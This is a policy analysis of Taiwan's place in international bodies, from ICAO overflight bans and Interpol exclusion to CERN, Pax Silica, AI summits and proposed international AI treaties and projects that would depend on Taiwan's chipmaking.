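President Lai Ching-te was due to fly to Eswatini, Taiwan's only diplomatic ally in Africa, on 22 April 2026. He had to postpone the trip after Mauritius and Seychelles withdrew permission for his plane to cross their airspace. *賴清德專機遭撤飛航許可 美國動起來促ICAO要求非洲兩小國解釋* (顏, 2026) reports that China had put pressure on three African countries.

*US takes China dispute over Taiwan flight restrictions to UN aviation body* (Arab Times, 2026) reports that the United States took the matter to ICAO in November and asked it to investigate the two countries. The German trade article *Überflugsperre für Taiwans Präsidenten* adds that the request went to the ICAO Council. Taiwan could not have used ICAO's disputes procedure itself, because Article 84 lets the Council decide only disagreements between "contracting States".

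China, the United States and Belize, which recognises Taipei, all sit on the enlarged Council. A Council member may not vote on a dispute to which it is a party. If the United States brought a formal case against Mauritius and Seychelles alone, that rule would not stop China from voting, even though the United States sees the affair as part of its quarrel with China.

Article 84 is of limited value even to ICAO members. It gave Qatar a procedure and some leverage, but no quick way to get its planes through the airspace that four Arab states closed to them in 2017. Qatar invoked the article that year, and the four states challenged the Council's authority as far as the International Court of Justice, where they lost in 2020. The governments settled the dispute in January 2021, before the Council had ruled on the closure itself.

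Membership would not have guaranteed Lai's flight either. The convention lets a government refuse passage over its territory to any other government's aircraft on state business. Mauritius and Seychelles would have a weaker case for refusing passage over the open ocean, where they manage the airspace but do not own it.

Six months after Lai's trip failed, a Pakistani ban affected ordinary passengers too. Taiwan's two main international carriers, China Airlines and EVA Airways, stopped flying over Pakistan from 25 October. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said his country followed a one-China policy and allowed only Chinese airlines through, according to Orient Aviation's *Pakistan closes its airspace to airlines from Taiwan* (2026). The Express Tribune's *In support of One-China policy, Pakistan bans Taiwanese airlines* (2026) cites Bloomberg as saying this was the first ban of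 its kind by any country. Beijing itself lets Taiwanese airlines use its airspace, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan closes airspace to Taiwanese airlines under One-China policy* (2026).

The two airlines had sent 14 flights over Pakistan on 24 October. Over the next few days, at least 12 of their flights between Asia and Europe instead crossed Russia, whose airspace both had avoided since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Oil cost more than US$115 a barrel, so any longer route was expensive. These figures are from Bloomberg's report, as relayed by the Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026). Taiwan's foreign ministry accused Pakistan of "parroting China's distorted narrative".

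ch-aviation's *Pakistan restores overflight rights to Taiwan carriers* reports that Pakistan has since lifted the ban. ICAO membership might not have prevented it, since Pakistan and India are both members and in April 2025 they closed their airspace to each other's airlines. Under the convention, a scheduled flight needs permission from the country it flies over, or another agreement that allows it. Taiwan's unusual position still gave Pakistan a pretext, and Taiwan had no formal procedure for answering it.

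### How Taiwan left Interpol

Interpol's constitution has a looser entry rule than the Chicago Convention. Under Article 4, any "country" may propose an official police body as a member, which the General Assembly must approve by a two-thirds majority. Police forces work together through Interpol, but the governments of its 196 member countries appoint the assembly's delegates, according to INTERPOL (2026).

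Interpol was not part of the UN, so Resolution 2758 did not bind it, and the Republic of China kept its membership until 1984. That September the assembly admitted the People's Republic and recognised it as China's only representative. Taiwan's police could have stayed with a lesser status under the name "Taiwan, China", but Taipei refused and left.

Two years later, Taipei kept its membership of the Asian Development Bank despite the name imposed on it there. The comparison suggests that leaving Interpol was a mistake. It is imperfect because the bank changed only the member's name, while at Interpol Taiwan would also have lost its rank as a member and become in effect a branch of China's police. Still, Taiwan might have found it easier to improve a poor position inside Interpol than to regain one from outside.

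Rejoining Interpol would require a two-thirds vote, which Taiwan would probably lose. That majority is hard for a disputed government to win, but not impossible. The Palestinians won it in 2017 over Israel's objections, while Kosovo failed in 2018 despite getting more votes in favour than against. Observer status would need fewer changes, but Interpol has turned down requests for it, citing its 1984 decision.

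### What police do without Interpol

Each member country has a National Central Bureau, an office that links its police to Interpol. The bureaus use I-24/7, a secure network, to send messages and search Interpol's databases. A member can ask Interpol to circulate a red notice, a request for police worldwide to find a wanted person and, where their law allows, provisionally arrest them.

| Task | A member's police | Taiwan's police |
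|---|---|---|
| Ask about a suspect | Search the databases directly | Ask a friendly force to search |
| Find a fugitive | Request a red notice | Approach governments one by one |
| Warn about a stolen passport | Enter it in the shared database | Send the details to each partner separately |
| Follow suspicious money | National bureaus, or the Egmont Group | The Egmont Group, where Taiwan is a member |

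The last of these substitutes, the Egmont Group, works well. It connects government units that analyse suspicious payments. In 2026 Taiwanese and American police uncovered fraud and money laundering by Prince Holding Group and seized hundreds of millions of dollars in assets. Chiu Shao-chou, who heads Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau, writes in *Connecting global law enforcement capabilities to jointly create a seamless security architecture* (2026) that Taiwan's investigation won Egmont's prize for the best case of the year.

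Chiu also describes operations with the United States, Japan, Singapore, the Philippines and others that led to the seizure of 430 kilograms of cocaine and 1.8 tonnes of ketamine. Taiwan posts police liaison officers abroad and holds its own conferences. Eswatini's police chief came to Taiwan for one of these in June 2026 and backed Taiwan's participation in Interpol, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026).

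These arrangements are strongest with governments that already trust Taiwan. In a March 2016 law calling for a strategy to make Taiwan an observer at Interpol, the US Congress complained that Taiwan's police had to rely on second-hand information from friendly nations. A partner has to find time to run the search and decides how much of the result to share. That may not matter in a drug investigation that lasts months, but it could matter a great deal when an airport officer has half an hour to decide whether to let a passenger board.

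### "Unimpeded" channels

Beijing says that Taiwan already has what it needs. On 4 November 2026, Zhu Fenglian of the Taiwan Affairs Office said that Taiwan had no right to join Interpol because it was part of China. She said that China and Interpol had made "proper arrangements" for Taiwan, and that Taiwan's police had "unimpeded channels" to the national bureaus of all member countries, according to Xinhua's *Taiwan has no right to join Interpol* (2026).

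Three weeks later, a news site in St Kitts and Nevis, which recognises Taipei, published Chiu's appeal. He wrote that Taiwan's lack of direct access to I-24/7 "hinders intelligence exchange and law enforcement coordination". On the same day, the site published a stronger version by Taiwan's ambassador, Tao (2026), who argued in *Global Security Has No Room for Blind Spots* that without the network Taiwanese police "cannot share or receive real-time intelligence" on cross-border threats.

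Zhu spoke of contact with the bureaus, while Chiu spoke of access to the network that connects them, so they do not quite contradict each other. A Taiwanese detective may well be able to email the Tokyo bureau and get a reply but be unable to search Interpol's records. Zhu's word "unimpeded" is therefore misleading even if every bureau replies. Tao's "cannot" overstates the exclusion, since joint operations like those Chiu describes would hardly be possible if Taiwan received no timely intelligence from anyone.

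Zhu gave no figures for how many requests Taiwan sends or how quickly it gets answers, and Chiu's article gives none for delays. Without these figures, outsiders can tell that Taiwan's access is worse than a member's but not by how much.

Interpol's General Assembly met in Hong Kong from 30 November to 3 December. Delegates from about 160 countries adopted resolutions on subjects including the pursuit of fugitives and AI-enabled cybercrime, according to *INTERPOL General Assembly supports new tools and processes to tackle global crime* (2026). Taiwan had no vote on them. Even a Taiwanese guest would have found it awkward to visit Hong Kong, because Beijing's 2024 guidelines threaten supporters of Taiwan's independence with prosecution.

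### Whether exclusion endangers other people

Taiwan's supporters argue that excluding it harms everyone. Chiu warns of lost evidence, escaping suspects and hidden money. In October 2026 a US senator said that Chinese pressure over Taiwanese presidential flights could threaten international travellers, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. senator warns China's flight restrictions threaten international travelers* (2026).

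The best argument that Taiwan's exclusion from Interpol is dangerous concerns passports. Taiwanese citizens can enter more than 100 countries without a visa, which makes their passports valuable to criminals, and Chiu says police have uncovered many cases of foreign gangs trading in them. Only the government that issued a passport can report it to Interpol's database of lost and stolen documents. A border officer in a country with no separate arrangement with Taipei may therefore search for a stolen Taiwanese passport and find nothing wrong. The United States has an arrangement because Taiwan joined its visa waiver programme in 2012, and members have to report missing passports. Many smaller countries probably have no such arrangement. The danger is easy to understand, but Chiu and Tao describe it in general terms and do not trace a particular crime to a failed search.

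Chiu describes an online forum for images of child sexual abuse that had more than 5,000 members and as many as 4,000 victims from Taiwan, China, Hong Kong, Macao and Malaysia. Taiwan's police broke it up in 2024 by following cryptocurrency payments. Other countries would benefit from working with such investigators. But Taiwan solved this case without Interpol membership, and Chiu does not show that membership would have ended the abuse sooner.

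Disruption to aviation is well documented. Airlines have flown around firing zones and over Russia, passengers have missed holiday flights, and a president has postponed a state visit. The danger is not well documented, and no known air accident has been blamed on Taiwan's absence from ICAO. This is partly because Taiwan's regulator applies rules it did not help write, and its success weakens the safety argument for admitting Taiwan.

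The evidence of harm to Taiwan and its citizens is firmer. In April 2016 Kenya deported 45 Taiwanese fraud suspects to China despite Taipei's protests, and other governments later did the same with hundreds more. Taiwan's police lost the chance to question people they wanted to investigate, and the suspects faced trial under a government that had never ruled them. Interpol membership might not have changed Kenya's decision, since Kenya recognises Beijing and many of the victims were in China. Taiwan's substitutes for membership depend on other governments' willingness to deal with it, which is least certain where Beijing has the most influence.

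## Institutes, companies and non-signatories in science and AI projects

Taiwan's police and aviation officials are excluded from Interpol and ICAO, so they deal with whichever foreign partners are willing. Its physicists have a more settled arrangement at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Taiwanese institutes have built parts of the detectors there and helped choose the experiments' leaders, although Taiwan's government has no seat. Taiwan can also attend a group's meetings without signing its founding text, let Taiwanese companies sign instead, or set up a body of its own.

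### Research institutes at CERN

CERN's convention admits only states as members, and neither Taiwan nor China is a member. But each experiment at CERN is a collaboration of institutes, with its own rules and an elected leader, and institutes from non-member countries can join. ATLAS and CMS are the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator. Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, belongs to ATLAS, while National Taiwan University and National Central University belong to CMS.

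An institute applies to join the collaboration, and the institutes already in it decide whether to admit it. The agency that funds its research then signs a memorandum of understanding with CERN about money and equipment. Taiwan's science funding agency is part of its government, so the government has some part in this. But the agency signs as a funder of physics, and its signature does not require CERN's members to treat Taiwan as a state.

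Each funding agency pays a share of an experiment's common running costs in proportion to the number of authors with doctorates its institutes have on the experiment's papers. Institutes also supply equipment. Taiwan provided silicon sensors for CMS and optical components for ATLAS. National Taiwan University and the Institute of High Energy Physics in Beijing are among several centres that assemble detector modules for an upgrade of CMS.

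| Decision | Who takes it | Taiwan's part |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads an experiment and which institutes may join | The experiment's collaboration board | Its institutes are represented and vote |
| The experiment's running costs | A review board of funding agencies and CERN managers | Its funding agency takes part |
| CERN's own budget, its director-general and new accelerators | The CERN Council, made up of member states | No vote |

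The computing grid works in a similar way. The collider produces far more data than CERN can process alone, so CERN sends copies to large "Tier-1" centres, which store and reprocess them. Smaller centres run simulations and analyses. When the collider started up, Academia Sinica ran one of the 11 Tier-1 centres, the only one in Asia. Tier-1 centres promised to be available to receive data 99 percent of the time while the accelerator was running. Each funder pledges processing power and storage a year at a time. The grid's memorandum is not legally binding, but the grid publishes figures on each centre's reliability, so a centre that falls short mainly risks its reputation.

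Taiwan's name has caused little trouble. Taiwanese physicists' addresses on CMS papers end in "Taiwan", while the acknowledgements have listed Taiwan's funding agency under "Taipei" and other agencies under their countries. Physicists from institutes in Beijing sign the same papers. Listing an author's address does not imply a position on sovereignty, and Chinese physicists could avoid appearing beside Taiwanese ones only by leaving the experiments.

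The CERN Council can end an institute's participation even if the institute has a vote inside an experiment. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council decided to let CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia lapse in November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their place at the laboratory, although those institutes had the same rights in the collaborations as Taiwan's. Taiwan is at less risk, because China has no vote in the Council and the members have no comparable dispute with Taiwan. But Taiwanese institutes would have no vote if the Council ever considered their position.

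### Pax Silica, from guest to non-signatory

Pax Silica is a US-led group that tries to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. China is not a member. Factories in Taiwan make about 90 percent of the advanced logic chips that AI requires, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026), but Taiwan has not signed the group's founding declaration.

The group first met in Washington on 12 December 2025. The State Department had left Taiwan off the list of participants and guests that it published the day before. A spokesperson then said that Taiwan was coming as a special guest, according to TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Invited As Special Guest to US Pax Silica Summit*. An American fact sheet credited Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development with guest contributions.

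Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs the initiative, denied that Washington had sidelined Taiwan. He told reporters that Taiwan had attended every session where "one would expect Taiwan to play an important role", as quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan made 'essential contributions' at Pax Silica summit* (2025). He mentioned sessions on manufacturing and semiconductors, but it is unclear from his remarks whether the Taiwanese delegates attended the others.

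On 27 January 2026, at their yearly economic talks, Taiwan and the United States signed a joint statement in which they agreed to "endorse the principles of the Pax Silica Declaration" and to work "in close coordination with the Pax Silica signatories". Taiwan did not sign the declaration itself. The joint statement did not address whether it would, according to Sean Lin's *Lai* (2026), a news report on President Lai's response to the statement.

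The second summit took place in Washington on 25 and 26 June. Isabel Hou, a deputy minister of digital affairs, represented Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) describes Taiwan as a "non-signatory participant". Nine signatories, including Germany and the European Union, had joined that week, bringing the total to 24, according to CNA's *美主導矽盛世倡議成員增至24個 聚焦AI供應鏈安全* (2026). CNA reported that Taiwan's foreign ministry presented the meeting as a way to widen the island's international space.

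| Date | Signatories | Taiwan's position |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7 | Guest |
| Early February 2026 | 10 | Endorses the principles in a statement with the United States |
| June 2026 | 24 | Non-signatory participant |
| August 2026 | 25 | No announced change |

The August figure comes from ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by an American technology think tank.

### What a signature commits a government to

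Signing the declaration creates few duties. In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry, the governments "affirm", "recognize", "encourage" and "seek" but hardly ever promise. They want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and build trusted data centres and networks. They intend to cooperate in screening foreign investment and responding to unfair trade practices. The nearest thing to a benefit is a pledge to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology.

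The declaration contains no voting rules, membership fees or procedure for settling disputes. Singapore's digital ministry, which signed for its government, calls it non-binding (MDDI, 2025). In January 2026 British minister Stephen Doughty told Parliament that the United Kingdom had signed but made no financial contribution, according to Parallel Parliament's *USA* (2026).

Taiwan therefore loses little legally by not signing Pax Silica, which gives its signatories no enforceable rights. A WTO member that stays outside an agreement, by contrast, loses rights it could enforce. Taiwan mainly lacks a say over the text and a public place on the list of signatories. It may also miss informal discussions among the signatories, though outsiders cannot tell how much happens in them.

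### Why Taiwan has not signed

In December 2025 Helberg explained that Washington did not want to duplicate its existing economic dialogue with Taipei. When a reporter asked whether Taiwan could become a full participant, he asked for room "to let sensitive conversations unfold on a bilateral basis". Later that month he said Taiwan might sign the declaration if the two sides could agree on wording that suited Taiwan.

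The point about duplication is unconvincing, because Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom all signed even though they already had technology agreements with the United States. Taiwan's case looks even more unusual beside the EU's. The EU, like Taiwan, was a guest in December, and the Commission signed on its behalf six months later (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The EU is not a state either, so the group evidently does not strictly require statehood.

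Helberg's remark about the text is more revealing. The declaration refers to "our peoples" and "our respective economies", wording Taiwan could sign as easily as it joined APEC. But it also includes the aims of making "our nations stronger" and deepening "national security cooperation". A government that signed this beside Taiwan might appear to accept Taiwan as one of those nations. The EU's signature doesn't raise this problem because nobody claims the EU is part of another country. This explanation is an inference, since neither Washington nor Taipei has publicly named these words as the obstacle. If they were the only difficulty, a few changes of wording would resolve it.

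Other governments' relations with Beijing are probably a larger part of the difficulty. After the first summit, Peng Qing'en of Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office criticised the United States for giving Taiwanese separatists a stage, according to CGTN's *China criticizes U.S. summit for platform given to Taiwan separatists* (2025). Beijing objected even though Taiwan was only a guest and Beijing itself had not asked to join the group. Most of the signatories trade heavily with China, and each would have to justify appearing on a list with Taiwan. Washington also had reason for caution in 2026, when Trump met Xi several times.

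### Whether China's absence is enough

China's absence from a body does not guarantee Taiwan full membership, although the WTO and the WHO might suggest that it does. Taiwan took part in Pax Silica first as a guest and then as a non-signatory, even though China stayed out and most other conditions favoured Taiwan. The United States, Taiwan's main supporter, wrote the invitations. There was no treaty to amend, the commitments were weak, and the group's purpose depended on chips made in Taiwan.

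China's absence does help, as in the southern bluefin tuna commission, where Taiwan has a full vote. But the members there needed a binding promise from Taiwan to bring its boats under the quotas, whereas the United States can get most of what it wants from Taiwan without the other signatories. Under a trade agreement of January 2026, Taiwanese companies committed US$250 billion of investment to American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another US$250 billion in credit for them, according to the Stimson Center. Taiwan was included because it is indispensable, but that also gave the United States a reason to deal with it separately.

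In March 2026 Taiwan also took part "in an advisory capacity" in a defence partnership's meeting on linking its members' defence industries, the Taipei Times reported. Su Tzu-yun, an analyst at a Taiwanese defence institute, called this a step up from observer and thought Taiwan might become a formal member. His view suggests that a lower rank can lead to membership. Taiwan may eventually join Pax Silica too, since US officials have hinted that it could sign, but the number of signatories more than tripled in the group's first six months without including Taiwan.

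### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten of the group's governments signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Taiwan was not among the ten. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists them as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

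Taiwan's absence from the new text means less than its absence did in December 2025, because the EU and Germany did not sign either. The text matters more for the five working groups it proposes, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. If these groups start to settle details such as common security standards for chip factories, a government outside them would have to follow rules it had not helped write, as Taiwan does in aviation.

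PaxPass, a scheme Helberg presented in June to speed trusted cargo through customs, could have more direct effects. It would combine checks on a shipment's origin with an AI assessment of its risk. The State Department has proposed up to US$50 million for what appears to be the same system, starting in Panama, though Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that it had awarded the money. The available plans leave open which companies would count as trusted shippers. That decision could matter more to Taiwanese chip exporters than whether their government signs the declaration.

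### Taiwan's place in AI bodies

Taiwan has no seat in the main intergovernmental bodies on AI. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU set up a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Neither China nor Taiwan was a founding member, and Taiwan apparently has not joined since.

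The network also seems to be evidence that China's absence is not enough for Taiwan to join, though weaker evidence than Pax Silica. Taiwan has had a government-backed centre for evaluating AI since December 2023 that it could send, and the network has no treaty that would stop it. But there is no public record of Taiwan applying or of a member turning it down. The network's founders may simply have invited the governments they already worked with on AI safety.

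The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. China, 27 other countries and the EU signed the declaration there, and China also signed the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025. Taiwan's government signed neither. The summits have no charter and no members, so each host decides whom to invite, as Kenya did for the ocean conference in Mombasa. A host that wants China's signature has a reason to leave Taiwan's government out. Taiwanese researchers and company staff may still attend if the host admits them as individuals.

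One of the two AI bodies the UN created in August 2025 is a scientific panel of 40 experts. The General Assembly appoints them, and they serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. The panel's nationality limit could still be an obstacle for Taiwanese scientists. No more than two members may share a nationality, so if the UN applied its usual label, "Taiwan, Province of China", Taiwanese scientists would compete with candidates from the mainland for two places. None of the experts appointed in February 2026 appears to come from Taiwan.

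The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments that is also open to companies, researchers and campaigners. Taiwan's government has no seat there because it has none in the UN. A Taiwanese university or firm might get in, but the UN would have to accept its registration, and Beijing could object as it did to the Wikimedia Foundation.

### Companies that sign beside governments

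At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed safety commitments. They promised to publish plans for handling severe risks and to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks within limits. The signatories included Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, but no company from Taiwan. The governments at the summit signed separate texts.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signers promised to have AI tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did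 not sign.

This format avoids the question of statehood, because nobody mistakes a firm for a state when it signs beside a government. TSMC could therefore join such a text without any signatory changing its position on Taiwan. France had used the format before, in a 2018 call on security in cyberspace that local governments and other public authorities also signed. A Taiwanese agency might even be able to sign as a public authority, though Beijing would be more likely to object to an agency than to a company.

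A company can make promises about its own conduct. A chipmaker could agree to keep records of who buys its most advanced chips, report suspicious orders and let outside auditors into its factories. Only a government can license exports, search another firm's data centre or punish a smuggler. A promise by TSMC would not bind its competitors in Taiwan or the many firms there that assemble servers.

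Companies are also vulnerable to pressure. TSMC has factories in Shanghai and Nanjing, and Beijing could make them harder to run if it disliked a text that TSMC had signed, while the Taiwanese government has already lost most of what Beijing can take from it diplomatically. Companies' vulnerability hardly matters for the Paris Call, which requires little of its signers. An agreement with real inspections would give Beijing, and some customers, a stronger motive to press a company to withdraw.

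### A body that Taiwan founded

On 19 September 2026 President Lai announced a new organisation in Taipei, the World Alliance for Disaster Management. It aims to improve disaster preparedness and response, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan launches alliance to strengthen global disaster preparedness* (2026). Lai called it the first intergovernmental organisation that Taiwan had led and established in 55 years, that is, since 1971, when the World Vegetable Center was founded. The members plan to train together, hold joint exercises and operations, and share information.

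As the host, Taiwan could choose the name, the rules and the guests. The alliance has 13 founding members: Taiwan, 11 of the countries that recognise it, and self-governing Somaliland, which Somalia claims. Another 17 participants joined as observers and 11 as partners. *A table, not a seat* (Huljak, 2026) reports that bodies from countries that do not recognise Taiwan, including government offices, local authorities and disaster agencies, joined at these lower ranks.

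In the alliance, Taiwan was offering the seats rather than seeking one. It had accepted observer status at the World Health Assembly because other governments would not treat it as a state. In Taipei, foreign agencies chose a lesser status so that their own governments would not seem to recognise Taiwan. Full membership followed diplomatic recognition of Taiwan almost exactly, even though China had no part in writing the rules. The alliance is therefore stronger evidence than Pax Silica that the obstacle also lies in other governments' policies.

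The founding members are mostly small countries, and their support varies. Huljak notes that five allied ambassadors signed the 2026 letter asking the UN to include Taiwan, down from nine in each of the two previous years. Some of the countries that did not sign still spoke up for Taiwan in the General Assembly. An organisation that relied on these governments alone would have few rescue teams and little money beyond Taiwan's own.

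The observers and partners may therefore be more useful to the alliance than most of its members. Huljak recommends that Central European countries take part through their disaster agencies, and thinks a shared vocabulary of resilience and preparedness can make cooperation normal without anyone changing their position on Taiwan's status. These agencies can share flood warnings or train with Taiwanese rescuers under their existing powers. They need their governments' agreement to commit their countries to sending help in a disaster, and governments that have avoided joining the alliance may be reluctant to give it.

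## Which arrangements a joint AI project could borrow

Taiwan had to recruit members for its disaster alliance, and most of those that joined were small countries. In a joint AI project, by contrast, other governments would need Taiwan, because its factories make most of the chips that train and run advanced models.

### Taiwan's share of advanced chips

Klingler-Vidra's *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at more than 90 percent. TSMC also controls essentially all the capacity for the advanced packaging that joins an AI processor to its memory, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

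Those figures are for TSMC, which also has factories abroad. The OECD's *The chip landscape* counts capacity by factory location. In September 2025 Taiwan, which the OECD lists as "Chinese Taipei", could process 1.55 million wafers a month for advanced logic chips, compared with 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China. The OECD's category includes chips several generations older than those in AI data centres. Planned factories would add 0.62 million wafers a month in the United States and 0.47 million in Taiwan, so Taiwan would still lead, but by less.

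Taiwan's share of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity is also forecast to fall. It was 71 percent in 2021, and the market research firm TrendForce (2025) forecast 58 percent by 2030. Nine months later it lowered that forecast to 55 percent, with 28 percent in the United States, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). A project that started now would depend on Taiwan for years, though somewhat less each year.

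### What published proposals say about Taiwan

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The proposed organisation is modelled on Intelsat, which governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The new organisation's nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included because they are essential to the chip supply chain, although Taiwan is more essential to it than any of them.

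Taiwan could still join as a non-founding member. The draft treaty invites "economic areas" and names China, the EU and "Chinese Taipei" as examples. Turning away a willing applicant would take two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52 percent, so nobody could keep Taiwan out without American support.

Taiwan might not get a vote, however. Forethought's plan gives votes only to countries, and Forethought does not explain whether an economic area counts as one. A vote might also make little difference, since the founders would together hold 67 percent of the vote. Only the founders would hold parts of the encrypted AI models and the switches that could shut down the data centres. Members would get the right to buy frontier chips, so if Taiwan stayed out, it would be making chips it had no guaranteed right to buy. Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many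 of its details to be wrong.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would exclude Taiwan as a member but bind it to the rules. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under international monitoring. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, each with a veto.

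The parties to this treaty are "States". Scher and colleagues write that any AI agreement must address Taiwan because of TSMC. They suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound and open its facilities to inspection, following the example of its three-party nuclear agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

The draft would need changes before this could work. Its first article lets only parties own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Read literally, that would put TSMC's factories in breach as soon as it took effect. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need written approval from American and Chinese on-site inspectors, so Taiwan would have to let Chinese officials into its data centres.

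The nuclear precedent is also less favourable than they suggest. They describe Taiwan as following the Non-Proliferation Treaty without having signed it, but Taipei ratified the treaty in 1970 and had to accept inspections to buy American reactors. A declaration on AI with no treaty or inspections behind it would be a weaker promise.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) rejects a joint project with China as "neither feasible nor desirable". It proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, including Taiwan and TSMC. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, which sorted partner countries into tiers by how much they paid.

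The same paper proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would need only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The members would start with a register of advanced chips. Reports from six companies, including TSMC, would be enough to compile it. The members would then add random audits, and later security features built into the chips. Finally, they would withhold advanced chips from states that did not take part in an international AI agency. If that agency excluded Taiwan by admitting only states, Taiwan would be helping to enforce a rule that cut off its own supply.

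*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls for countries other than the United States and China to build frontier AI together. Its executive summary does not mention Taiwan. It measures the balance of power by who controls AI computing capacity: about 75 percent for the United States, 15 percent for China and 5 percent for the EU. Taiwan has very little weight on this measure because it sells most of its chips abroad. Counting data centres also understates Taiwan's role. The Taipei Times reported that the United States had 5,427 of them in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country, yet Taiwan's TSMC made nearly all the cutting-edge AI chips. The European "gigafactories" in the blueprint, with more than 100,000 AI chips each, would probably depend on TSMC too.

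### What a project would need from Taiwan

A project that builds AI mainly needs chips, money and secrecy. A project that controls AI needs data on how many chips Taiwan makes and where they go. Either would have to decide whether Taiwan gets a vote in return. The table matches these needs with arrangements Taiwan already has elsewhere. The matches are an interpretation of Taiwan's record and do not come from the proposals.

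| Need | Arrangements that supply it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Assured chip supply | WTO membership, in part | WTO members can enforce trade rules against Taiwan, but it has not promised them any quantity of chips |
| Production records and inspection | The three-party nuclear agreement; the Pacific tuna commission | Neither deals with factories full of trade secrets |
| Export controls | WTO membership, in part | It rests on Taiwan's control of its own trade but creates no duty to restrict exports |
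| Protection of secrets | The Egmont Group, in part | It covers financial intelligence, not chip designs or AI models |
| Money | The Asian Development Bank; the experiments at CERN | Taiwan pays into the bank under a name it rejects, and has no vote in CERN's Council |
| A vote | APEC; the WTO; the Pacific and southern bluefin tuna commissions | The southern bluefin vote rests on a resolution that others could change |

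Taiwan's observer seat at the World Health Assembly and its place at Pax Silica let it attend meetings, which may help it win a better arrangement. But a joint AI project could not rely on either one for chips or inspections.

A joint AI project would need new terms for export controls, because Taiwan is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main group through which governments coordinate controls on goods with military uses. Taiwan runs its own system, and in June 2025 it added the Chinese technology companies Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. The project could therefore ask Taiwan to apply a common list under its existing laws.

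Protecting secrets would be harder. Other governments would worry about Chinese spies in Taiwan, while TSMC would worry about inspectors from countries with rival chipmakers. None of Taiwan's existing arrangements has had to solve this problem. Records of which chips leave a factory reveal its customers, and records of faulty chips show how well its process works. Counting only finished chips as they leave the packaging plant would reveal less to inspectors, but it would miss any chips removed earlier.

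### A club without China

A group of allies that builds AI together could make Taiwan a full member. No government in the group would claim the island, and the southern bluefin tuna commission shows that Taiwan can have a full vote in such a body. But CNA reported that Pax Silica kept adding signatories while Taiwan had still not signed. The AI project's founders would need to settle Taiwan's membership before other governments started to sign.

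The best arrangement would give Taiwan a vote from the first day and use the same term for every member. APEC uses "economy". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of AI rules, uses "jurisdiction" for Taiwan, Japan, Germany and others. Taiwan qualifies as a jurisdiction because it makes and enforces its own AI rules. As used there, the term "carries no implication as to political or diplomatic status".

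Some governments might still refuse to sign a treaty beside Taiwan. The club could then create a second body, in which Taiwan has a vote, to divide the chips, computing time and costs. The southern bluefin tuna commission created a similar body for its own work. To make Taiwan's place safer than it is in that commission, the treaty itself should establish the second body and require that body's consent to any change in its membership.

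The club could also buy AI services jointly. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends binding, reciprocal government purchasing, within or alongside US-led groups such as Pax Silica. Taiwan already opens many public contracts to foreign bidders under the WTO's procurement agreement, so it could take part without a new legal category. But the agreement also requires equal treatment for members outside the club, which would limit how far the club could favour its own suppliers.

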